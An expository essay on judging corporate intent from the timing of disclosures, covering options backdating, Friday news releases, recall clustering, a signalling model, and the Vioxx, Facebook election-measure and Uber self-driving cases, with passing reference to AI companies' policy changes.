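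Share prices also let researchers rank every day of a month by its closing price, so they did not have to judge for themselves which dates looked convenient. Heron and colleagues found that, before the two-day rule, the share of grants dated on the day with the month's lowest price was almost nine percentage points higher than expected. Researchers have no similar way to rank the days of a month by how useful each would have been to an AI company for loosening a usage policy.

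Yet good measurements did not reveal the mechanism. Lie proposed backdating in November 2004, almost ten years after Yermack's first draft. Yermack had compared several explanations, but a likelihood ratio can only compare explanations somebody has thought of. Shares are about as likely to rise after a grant under backdating as under spring-loading, so more evidence of the same kind would have strengthened the case that something was wrong without identifying the mechanism.

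The market-wide returns were Lie's first evidence that fitted one explanation much better than the others. The reporting rule provided stronger evidence. It removed the opportunity to backdate but left executives free to receive options before good news, so the explanations made opposite predictions about what would follow. Companies also did not choose when the rule took effect.

### From the pattern to named companies

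Evidence that backdating was widespread may be of little use in judging any one company. The companies in Heron and Lie's sample averaged about five grants each. An honest company with five grants has a one in 32 chance of a positive price difference every time. If all 7,774 companies had been honest and had made exactly five grants each, about 240 of them would still have had a positive difference on every grant.

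Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant, but they expected most would never be identified. Outsiders did not know how far back a company had looked for a low price, and a careful company could avoid suspicion by choosing the second-lowest. Proof against a particular company therefore had to come from its own records.

Regulators had found one case before Lie published. In 2003 the SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of waiting until the day after each quarterly board meeting, then pricing its options at the lowest share price since the previous quarter's meeting. According to the complaint, Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million. Cox told the Senate that academics' market data had given the SEC "the first clues something fishy was going on", which investigators then turned into solid leads.

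The practice became widely known through Mercury Interactive, another software company. After the SEC opened an inquiry in November 2004, investigators identified 49 cases between January 1996 and April 2002 in which the company had set grant dates retroactively. Mercury spent more than $70 million in nine months investigating and correcting the problem. TurboChef Technologies, an oven maker, reported evidence in its accounts for 2006 that former managers and directors had chosen grant dates in hindsight, in some cases by picking the date with the lowest closing price in a given range.

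When Mercury's case became public in November 2005, the SEC was investigating about a dozen companies, and most commentators thought only a handful had backdated options. In March 2006 the Wall Street Journal began to name companies with suspicious grants. A year later, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under official investigation. An investigation does not prove guilt, but the number made it hard to argue that a few unusual companies explained the whole pattern.

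The SEC charged that the general counsel of Symbol Technologies, a maker of barcode scanners, had backdated executives' use of their options to buy shares, rather than the option grants themselves, by choosing favourable dates from a 30-day period. According to Cox, the company stopped because the two-day reporting deadline had made the practice unworkable.

In September 2006, *Testimony of Erik Lie* (Lie, 2006) urged the Senate to require companies to report grants on the day they made them, because the two-day deadline still left some room to choose the date. The SEC had adopted a different rule that July. If a board or its compensation committee approved a grant on a day other than the official grant date, the company had to disclose both dates. Investors could then see when the board or committee made its decision, whereas outsiders can rarely see when an AI company decided to change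 a policy.

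## Releasing bad news when few people are watching

Backdating worked because companies could record a false date. A company with unwelcome news can also influence outsiders without falsifying anything, by choosing when to release it. It can publish on a Friday, in the evening or on a day crowded with other news, or wait until a competitor has announced something similar. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026) models a sender who cannot lie but reports more often when things go well than when they go badly. The audience keeps using the reports as long as doing so leaves it no worse off than relying on what it already knew.

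To infer that someone meant to hide something, an outsider has to show that they chose the date and expected it to reduce attention. Researchers have been able to look for both in drug warnings, earnings reports and car recalls because there are enough dates to study.

### Drug safety alerts on Fridays

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a new side effect of a drug already on sale, it may publish a safety alert for doctors and patients. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) studied alerts from 1999 to 2016, when the FDA issued more of them on Fridays than on any other weekday. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media. Friday alerts were also 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage, and 23% to 66% fewer articles mentioned them.

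A Medscape article, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), describes how the researchers looked for effects on patients. They used the FDA's database of suspected side effects, which collects reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. For each of 441 alerts, they checked how far reports naming the drug as the main suspect had fallen after one, three and six months. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce side effects by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%. The difference was smaller over longer periods, as we would expect if news of Friday alerts spreads slowly but eventually reaches people.

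These estimates come from unverified reports, and nobody assigned the alerts to weekdays at random. If the FDA published its less newsworthy alerts on Fridays, those alerts would have received less coverage on any day. Joseph Ross of the Yale School of Medicine told Medscape that the effect was probably real. But he said the day mattered much less than whether the FDA issued an alert, because health records and professional guidelines eventually include the warning.

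### Lobbying and the choice of day

The evidence for intent is that companies which had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely than others to have their alerts announced on a Friday. About a third of their alerts came out that day, while other companies' alerts were spread more evenly through the week.

Even if lobbying caused the whole difference, it would explain only about a third of these Friday alerts. If a third of lobbying companies' alerts fell on Fridays, about one and a half times the rate for other companies, then the other companies' rate was about 22%. Out of every 100 alerts from lobbying companies, about 33 would fall on a Friday, and about 22 of those would have done so without lobbying. A critic who picked one of these Friday alerts and accused the company of timing it deliberately would be wrong about two times in three.

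It is also uncertain whether companies arranged any of them, because the FDA sets the date. A company would have had to persuade the agency to wait, or delay it in some other way. Diestre and colleagues did not know whether companies or the FDA were aware of the Friday effect, and said their study could not explain the behaviour of either.

An FDA press officer said the agency issues alerts as soon as it has all the information. If so, a Friday alert means that staff released the warning promptly instead of holding it over the weekend. Diestre thought they should hold it until the following week, since the extra attention would more than make up for the delay. But an agency that did this could be accused of withholding a warning.

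Lobbying companies may differ from others in ways that affect the date of an alert. They are probably larger and employ more lawyers, who may dispute its wording for longer. If discussions start early in the week and take several days, they will often end on a Friday without anyone planning it. Comparing alerts about the same company before and after it began lobbying would remove many of these differences.

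Office routine is another possible cause. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), which summarises research by Cohen, Gurun and Li, reports that the FDA's drug approvals surge at the end of the month and before holidays. The surges before the December holidays account for about 20% of approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the agency's decisions also cluster just before formal deadlines. If staff like to finish pending work before the weekend too, this could explain why Friday was the most common day for alerts. It would not explain why companies that lobbied had more Friday alerts than others, unless their cases also took longer.

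### Company earnings on Fridays

Companies choose the dates of their own earnings announcements, so it is clear who is responsible for the timing. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) examined 143,583 quarterly announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, of which 5.7% came on a Friday. They measured how strongly share prices responded when earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. For Friday announcements, the immediate response was 15% weaker than for those on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. Trading volume was 8% lower. Investors appeared to miss some of the Friday news at first and react to it later.

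DellaVigna and Pollet also reported in an earlier draft, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, that negative surprises were 45% more likely on Fridays. In their model, a manager who cares about today's share price releases sufficiently bad news on a day when many investors are distracted. A manager who cares only about the long-term price is indifferent to the timing, because the price ends up the same either way. A Friday announcement may therefore be evidence of short-term thinking.

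Other researchers disputed that Fridays distract investors. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes a test developed with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin. They found that even on Mondays to Thursdays, the market responded less to companies that had made at least one Friday announcement than to companies that had never made one. Among the Friday announcers, the response was no weaker on Fridays than on other days. Earlier studies had therefore mistaken a difference between companies for an effect of the day. The drug alert study is open to the same objection if the drugs that received Friday alerts attracted less attention all week.

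deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly, using more than 120,000 announcements from 2000 to 2011. They counted news articles, Google searches and downloads of company filings, and timed how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Attention was generally no lower on Fridays. It was lower after the stock market had closed, with 7% fewer articles and 19% fewer downloads, and on the busiest reporting days, with 12% fewer articles and 30% fewer downloads. Yet companies released worse news at all three times. When a company scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its share price fell around the day it published the schedule, so investors seem to have expected bad news before they saw any figures.

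deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers who released bad news on Fridays either were wrong about investors' attention or had some other motive. If they were wrong, their choice of day would still be evidence of intent. An outsider who wants to know what a company was trying to do needs to know what its managers believed about Fridays, and whether they were right is a separate matter.

The hour of an announcement may help to distinguish deliberate timing from routine. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies announced their worst news on Friday evenings, and that only these announcements looked like deliberate opportunism. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news, which is harder to explain by a busy schedule.

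The timing of an announcement can affect how much attention it gets, even when nobody chose that timing. A company that always reports on the third Tuesday of the month will report on the 15th if the month begins on a Tuesday, but on the 21st if it begins on a Wednesday. *Calendar rotations* (Noh, So and Verdi, 2021) used shifts of this kind, which are unrelated to the content of the news. Announcements that came earlier because of these shifts received more attention from the media and investors. The study covered 19,252 quarterly reports from 2004 to 2017, according to MIT Sloan.

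### Car recalls that follow a competitor's

A company can also hide bad news among other companies' bad news. Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and four colleagues studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 in *Hiding in the Herd*. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. In a common form, the expected rate of recalls at time t is:

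rate(t) = μ + Σ α × exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the base rate, and the sum is over all earlier recalls, at times tᵢ. Each recall raises the rate by α, and β determines how quickly that increase fades. The fitted model sorted recalls into those that led a cluster and those that followed.

The researchers found that 73% of recalls occurred in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. That is not much more than the six or so expected in 34 days at a steady rate, since the sample averages 65 recalls a year. In a Hawkes model, a busy season can also look like recalls triggering one another.

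The stock market penalty for leading a cluster was up to 67% larger than for following. The penalty was smallest for carmakers that followed soon after the leader, and leaders' penalties were larger the longer it had been since the previous cluster. A carmaker with a known defect therefore had a financial reason to wait for a competitor to go first and then follow quickly.

But a carmaker may also announce a recall soon after a competitor without having waited for the competitor to go first. In August 2017, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall. Honda's engineers could have known about their defect for months, or Ford's announcement could have prompted them to look. Ford and Honda could also have used the same supplier. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) showed in a model, in *Endogenous Information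 Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, that bad market news can also prompt companies to release information immediately. Those companies would have been holding the information back, though not necessarily in the hope that a competitor would go first.

Knowing when the company learned of the defect would help to distinguish these explanations. According to *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), the FDA requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report that date when they recall a product, but the US car safety regulator does not. Without the date, outsiders have to wait for internal documents, as they did with the painkiller Vioxx, or look for a substitute.

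In *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, Kim (2023) used reports of side effects to estimate when a drug company had reason to act. Companies under more pressure from the stock market took significantly longer to recall drugs. This held even among companies handling the same drug, so differences between products are less likely to explain the delay.

### When companies know that outsiders read their dates

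Once observers treat Friday news as a sign of concealment, a company that wants to hide something has a reason to avoid announcing it on a Friday. A simple game-theoretic model shows how strong this incentive is.

Suppose 30% of companies are concealing and 70% are open, and each has bad news that it must publish. Open companies publish when the news is ready, which is on a Friday 20% of the time. Concealing companies choose the day, and publish on a Friday with probability x. An observer who sees the date, and knows how both kinds of company behave, can calculate the probability that the company is concealing:

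After Friday news: 0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7 × 0.2)

After news on another day: 0.3(1 − x) / (0.3(1 − x) + 0.7 × 0.8)

The concealing company gains g by publishing on a Friday, because fewer people notice the news. Whichever day it publishes, it loses s times the probability that observers assign to concealment, so s is its loss if they are certain it is concealing something. The company prefers Friday as long as g is greater than s times the increase in that probability from publishing on a Friday rather than another day.

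If only one observer draws conclusions from release dates, concealing companies always choose Friday. A concealing company is then five times as likely as any other to release news on a Friday, so the observer who sees Friday news raises the estimated probability of concealment from 30% to 68%. News on any other day lowers it to zero.

If everyone draws inferences from release dates, companies trying to conceal bad news will keep releasing it on Fridays every time only if g is at least 68% of s. If g is lower, they will move some of it to other days, until the extra suspicion on Fridays exactly cancels the gain.

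| Gain from Friday, as a share of s | Concealing companies' news on Fridays | Likelihood ratio of Friday news | Estimate after Friday news | Estimate after other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% or more | 100% | 5 | 68% | 0% |
| 39% | 60% | 3 | 56% | 18% |
| 22% | 40% | 2 | 46% | 24% |
| 12% | 30% | 1.5 | 39% | 27% |
| 0% | 20% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, both kinds of company publish on Fridays equally often, so the date carries no information. This happens when companies no longer gain from publishing on Fridays, for instance because reporters have started to watch Fridays as closely as other days. As long as companies still gain something, the date remains weak evidence.

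Real companies do not always behave as the game predicts. deHaan and colleagues found no drop in attention on Fridays, the case in the last row, yet Friday news was still worse. The game assumes that companies know how closely people are watching, but managers who believed an outdated rule of thumb would not know this. Regulators may adjust too. In 2022 Diestre noticed that Friday drug alerts had become less common, but did not know whether the study was the reason.

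Open companies may also stop releasing bad news on Fridays to avoid suspicion. IBM generally does not announce earnings on Fridays, Mondays or holidays. If open companies published only 5% of their bad news on Fridays, concealing companies would have fewer releases to hide among. In the row where the gain is 22%, concealing companies would cut the share of their own bad news that they release on Fridays from 40% to 12%.

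A company hiding bad news is harder to detect if it releases the news at a time that many others use for ordinary reasons. About 45% of earnings announcements come immediately after the stock market closes. If open companies also publish then 45% of the time, even a company that always released its bad news then would produce a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. Changing the date need not look suspicious either, since 82% of companies change the weekday of their earnings announcement at least once in a given year.

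The more that depends on when a company releases news, the more the date reveals about its skill at choosing dates. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed in a general model that when the stakes are higher, an action reveals more about a person's ability to game the system and less about what the person would otherwise have done. A company that never releases bad news at a suspicious time may therefore just be better at managing publicity.

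Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend giving evidence that people can manipulate less weight than it seems to deserve. In their example, an observer starts with a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody manipulated the data. As people manipulate the data and the observer adjusts, the weight settles at 0.7. The observer would do better to commit to a weight of about 0.6, because people would then have less reason to manipulate the data, even though the data would then justify a weight of 0.75. A regulator could make such a commitment, but journalists would find it harder, because a reporter who ignored a suspicious date would leave the story to a competitor.

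### Dates that are costly to move

A date is still useful evidence if moving it would hurt a company that is hiding something more than it would help, or more than it would hurt an open company. The day of the week and the hour meet neither condition. A newswire charges the same fee at any time of day, and an AI company can publish a policy change on the same day as a product launch with almost no extra effort or expense.

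*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who wants to look good at a deadline such as an election. Releasing information early leaves more time for scrutiny, which is riskier for a sender with something to hide, so bad senders release later than good ones. Data on US presidential scandals and stock market flotations supported the model. A late release therefore arouses suspicion, while an early one can be credible because a bad sender who imitated it would run a greater risk of exposure.

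Dates that a company fixes before it knows the news are also useful, because it can't have chosen them to suit the news. Earnings dates seldom qualify, because companies set 88% of them after the quarter had ended, when most probably had a good idea of the results. But outsiders can often predict a date from a company's past practice and notice when the company chooses a different one. Johnson and So found in *Time Will Tell* that companies that scheduled their earnings announcements later than expected reported worse news than those that scheduled them earlier. Share prices did not reflect this until the announcement, so investors had largely ignored a useful signal.

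Large changes to the date of a launch, contract or withdrawal from sale are expensive. A company that holds back a product that would earn $1 billion a year loses about $19 million in sales each week. It might delay by two days to avoid an awkward coincidence, but it would need a stronger reason to delay by two months. It is therefore harder to arrange the order of two events for appearances when they are several months apart than when they fall in the same week.

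Outsiders can learn still more if they can verify when a company obtained its information. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) modelled a sender who receives one piece of evidence about a condition that may later change. If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender releases good news at once, because waiting can't make it look more recent. The sender still delays bad news until it is old enough that releasing it no longer lowers the audience's opinion of the current condition. Without a verifiable date, the sender may hold back good news to pass it off later as recent, and may release bad news only in occasional bursts or never.

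Verifiable dates can encourage the release of bad news only if conditions can improve. If a bad condition is permanent, old evidence of it is as damaging as new evidence, and in the model the sender never releases it, with or without a date.

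## Vioxx, Facebook and Uber: outside readings checked against internal documents

Outsiders seldom learn when a company received bad news. They eventually did in the cases of the painkiller Vioxx, Facebook's safety measures around the 2020 US election and Uber's self-driving cars, because lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries revealed internal documents. Anyone can now compare what people inferred from public events with what the companies knew at the time.

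### Merck and the heart risks of Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Berman (2021) puts its sales at more than $2.5 billion a year.

In a trial called VIGOR, Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries, but patients who took it had more heart attacks. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000. Heart attacks affected 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, or 17 and four patients according to Beasley Allen, a plaintiffs' law firm that also quotes a Merck press release with the same percentages. If the two drugs carried the same heart attack risk,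 a split at least this unfavourable to Vioxx would occur by chance in about one trial in 280.

The trial could not show which drug was responsible for the difference, because no group received a placebo. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks. Researchers who later pooled observational studies estimated that it prevented about 14%. A reduction of that size would have meant about 15 heart attacks on naproxen, compared with 17 on Vioxx, but there were only four. The same researchers pooled the randomised trials up to the end of 2000 and found that heart attacks were 2.3 times as common on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments.

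Some outsiders recognised the danger early. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, a history of drug safety monitoring, describes how scientists published warnings in leading journals and urged the FDA to request more safety trials. The FDA required Merck only to add precautions to the label, which it did in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a new trial found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in patients who had taken it for 18 months.

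Critics then accused Merck of having known about the risk since 2000. The public dates fit the accusation, since Merck sold the drug for almost four more years after VIGOR. But a company that sincerely believed the naproxen explanation could also have published the trial, added a precaution to the label, waited for better evidence and withdrawn the drug when that evidence showed a risk. The dates alone therefore had a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

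Court documents were more informative. In December 2005, three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, reported in *Expression of Concern* that the data they had received for the VIGOR article lacked three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. A Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 indicated that at least two of the article's authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

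Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance. It also said it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*. If so, the full count was public three months after the article. Yet Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, said he learned of it only when he gave evidence in a Vioxx lawsuit in November 2005, nearly five years after that meeting.

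Adding the three missing cases raises the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, or from about four times the number on naproxen to five times. A doctor who knew the full count would have been only slightly more worried. The omission is better evidence of how candid the authors were with the journal than of how dangerous the drug was. Merck also disclosed the cases to the FDA, which makes it harder to argue that the company was hiding them from everyone.

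Merck's own analysis from April 2001 is more damaging. It covered two trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo in patients who had Alzheimer's disease or were at risk of it, so naproxen could not explain any difference. The analysis showed a significant increase in deaths among patients on Vioxx, according to a review of company documents by Psaty and Kronmal that is summarised in *Reporting bias in medical research*. Merck did not promptly publish the analysis or give it to the FDA, and the published articles on the two trials described the drug as "well tolerated".

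Litigation also produced documents about the Advantage trial. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, the published results omitted some patients' deaths. Jeffrey Lisse, the trial paper's lead author, said that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft, and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) replied for Merck that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false" and that the company's marketing had given balanced information about risks. The brief letter did not discuss the Alzheimer's analysis.

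The suspicion that Merck knew more than it had published was therefore correct, at least from April 2001. This does not show that the company had privately rejected the naproxen explanation in 2000, when the critics' timeline begins.

### Facebook's election measures

Before the US election of 3 November 2020, Facebook prepared 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts. Staff called them "break the glass" measures. Many stayed in force after the vote, while supporters of President Trump used Facebook groups to organise under the slogan "Stop the Steal". The most detailed account of what happened to the measures is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack. It gives dates for individual measures, including these:

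| Measure | Introduced | Ended | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing posts with likely claims of voter fraud to fewer people | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new claims |
| Freezing comments in groups with a lot of hate speech and incitement | October | 1 December | 6 January |
| Showing posts to fewer people the likelier they were to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | 6 January |
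| Boosting news from higher-quality outlets | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January |
| Limiting each user to 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | After the attack |
| No longer recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | – |

On 2 December Facebook also announced that it would split up its civic integrity team, which was behind the measures and had led the company's election preparations. Fortune (2021) reported that the team had 300 people.

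Outsiders saw only part of this at the time. The news site The Information reported the break-up on 3 December, according to a timeline in *What's worse than an insurrection?*, by the campaign group Accountable Tech. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize 'authoritative' news outlets* (2020) and other reports had made the news boost public in November, and Deccan Herald later reported that Facebook had confirmed reversing it. The reporter Corin Faife observed the changes another way, by examining what users in Georgia saw before the state's Senate election on 5 January, after Facebook had again allowed political advertising there (*In Georgia, Facebook's changes brought back a partisan News Feed*, 2021).

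On 6 January a crowd broke into the Capitol. Nine months later Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, gave journalists and Congress a large collection of internal documents. She told *60 Minutes* that Facebook had turned the measures off as soon as the election was over "to prioritize growth over safety" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). In her Senate testimony, she said the company "wanted that growth back" (quoted by Media Matters).

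Facebook gave a different reason. Its head of integrity, Rosen (2021), wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had introduced the measures in response to warning signs, such as a rise in reported posts, and had gradually turned some off as those signs returned to earlier levels. Many remained in place until the inauguration on 20 January. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company had handled one part of its election plan.

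The documents support parts of both accounts. Facebook's data showed that violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December, when the company ended most of the measures in the table. On 7 December its security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum". Facebook had been discussing the reorganisation since the summer, so the election result did not prompt it, but the company chose to announce it that week.

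Haugen was right that growth mattered. The committee's staff found that Facebook had removed the limit on group invitations because it slowed the growth of groups. In Stop the Steal groups, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations. Facebook's assessment found that lower limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29%. But Facebook finished that assessment in February 2021, about two months after removing the limit, so it cannot have based the decision on those figures.

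For the company as a whole, the staff thought fear of the political right was a more important cause than the pursuit of growth. Facebook had no policy against false claims that an election was stolen, and executives worried that strict rules would mostly affect conservative users. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a group to study such claims. He wrote that Rosen refused because even studying them would "just create momentum and expectation for action". This account comes from Chakrabarti's feedback to the personnel department and gives one side of a workplace dispute. However, Brian Fishman, who led the team that handled dangerous organisations, also did not recall any such study before the attack.

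Some of the committee's investigators described their findings in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*. They had expected to find that platforms resisted stronger action to protect their profits, but found little direct evidence of this for the 2020 election. They wrote that proposals "were more likely to meet resistance for political reasons than explicitly financial ones". This finding carries some weight because it contradicted their expectations. It does not independently confirm the staff memo, because both came from the same investigation. The committee also never adopted the memo as a final report.

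Even with every date in the table, it would have been hard to tell which of these motives was at work, because under any of them Facebook would have relaxed the measures once the election was over. Twitter reversed some of its own changes at about the same time, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*, and both companies said the changes were no longer needed. The end of the election was therefore a common cause of the timing. But both companies could still have acted out of self-interest, since Twitter's measures had also reduced sharing, by 20%, and both had something to gain by ending them.

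Some of the dates resulted from a mistake. On 8 December a Facebook employee noticed that the company had accidentally switched off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hate speech. Staff chose not to restore them, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious". An outsider who saw the dates might have looked for a motive for the early switch-off and missed the later decision to leave the measures off.

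Haugen's reading was therefore partly right. Facebook did accept more safety risk to pursue other goals, but growth was only one of them, and probably not the main one.

### Uber's second safety operator

Uber began testing self-driving cars on public roads with two employees in each car. One watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat.

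On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second to give the operator time to act. The operator was looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone.

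Outsiders began to connect the crash to Uber's priorities within days. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) appeared six days after it. Uber's switch from two operators per car to one was a real reason for suspicion, because it removed a second person who could watch the road. Uber told the NTSB that the change had allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person.

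The most informative warning was still secret. On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers. According to Gizmodo, the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also criticised the operators' conduct and recommended putting a second person back in each car. Miller left for another job in March. The Information published the email on 10 December.

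The email shows that executives had received a specific warning, but not that they rejected it. Five days was enough time to stop the tests, but a company could also have spent that time looking into the complaint. An outsider would need the replies to Miller and any earlier complaints about single operators to tell whether executives had rejected the warning or were still looking into it.

Miller's figures also need checking. His claim of damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, while Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, or roughly two a month. In 33 of those, another vehicle had hit Uber's. Both counts could be right if Miller included minor damage and cars under manual control, but then his figure would be a less clear measure of how dangerous the self-driving software was.

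The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. The self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber had also encouraged operators to report one another. This became harder once each operator worked alone.

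The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The outside reading was more accurate than in the other two cases, but the inquiry reached its verdict by examining how Uber ran its tests. The five-month gap between Uber's switch to a single operator and the crash added little evidence, because the danger would have been the same if the crash had come after one month or after 20.

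Uber's return to testing shows how easily dates can mislead. The company suspended testing the day after the crash and spent the following months on internal and external safety reviews. It also changed its software and rewrote its training. On 20 December 2018, ten days after The Information published Miller's email, it resumed tests with two people in each car. Someone who knew only those last two dates might conclude that bad publicity had forced Uber to accept Miller's advice, but the company could hardly have done the software and training work in ten days.

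### The three cases compared

| | Vioxx | Facebook | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at the time | VIGOR's heart attack figures, the label change and the withdrawal | A few of the rollbacks and the break-up of the civic integrity team | Cars with a single operator and the crash |
| Hidden | The analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials | Most rollback dates, staff warnings and internal reasons | Miller's email and the weak supervision of operators |
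| How it came out | Lawsuits | A whistleblower and a congressional inquiry | A leak and an accident inquiry |
| Outside reading | Merck knew of the danger and kept selling | Facebook put growth before safety | Uber put faster testing before safety |
| Did it hold? | Partly: the documents show undisclosed evidence from 2001, but not what Merck believed in 2000 | Partly: growth played a role, but fear of political attack probably mattered more | Largely |
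| Would dates alone have been enough? | No: an honest mistake fits them too | No: every proposed motive fits them | No: the evidence lay in how Uber ran its tests |

In each case, the content of a public event was more useful than its date. Doctors could see from VIGOR's figures that Vioxx might be dangerous, regardless of when the figures were published. Anyone who knew that Uber had removed the second operator knew that it had given up a safeguard. Dates became important once internal documents were available, because the dates showed who knew what before a decision. The Alzheimer's analysis is incriminating because Merck had it more than three years before withdrawing Vioxx.

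### Cases that are known because they ended badly

These cases make outside suspicion look more reliable than it is. People remember them because patients died, a crowd stormed the Capitol and a car killed a pedestrian, and those disasters led to the lawsuits and inquiries that produced the documents. If a company removes a safeguard and nothing happens, there is rarely an investigation, and the case does not become an example.

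A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 companies each run one risky project, and ten of the projects end in disaster. Eight of those ten companies had removed a safeguard beforehand, but so had 30% of the companies whose projects ended well.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a safeguard | 8 | 297 | 305 |
| Kept its safeguards | 2 | 693 | 695 |
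| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Eight of the ten disasters followed the removal of a safeguard, but only eight of the 305 companies that removed one, or 2.6%, had a disaster. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, because 80% of the companies that had a disaster had removed a safeguard, compared with 30% of the others. If the others had removed safeguards just as often, the ratio would be 1 and a removal would not help predict a disaster. Someone who studied only the disasters would see the same 80% in either case, and might conclude that removing a safeguard is a reliable sign of trouble.

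The comparison is even harder when the question is a company's priorities, because whether and when a company causes harm depends on luck as well as care. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. If Herzberg had crossed at another moment, Uber's priorities would have been the same, but Miller's email might never have become public.

Similar warnings about other painkillers in the same class as Vioxx led to different outcomes. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, an expert committee recommended that Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra stay on sale with prominent warnings about heart risks, according to *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials. The FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, but not Celebrex. A history of this class that included only Vioxx would make the early warnings seem to predict withdrawal better than they did.

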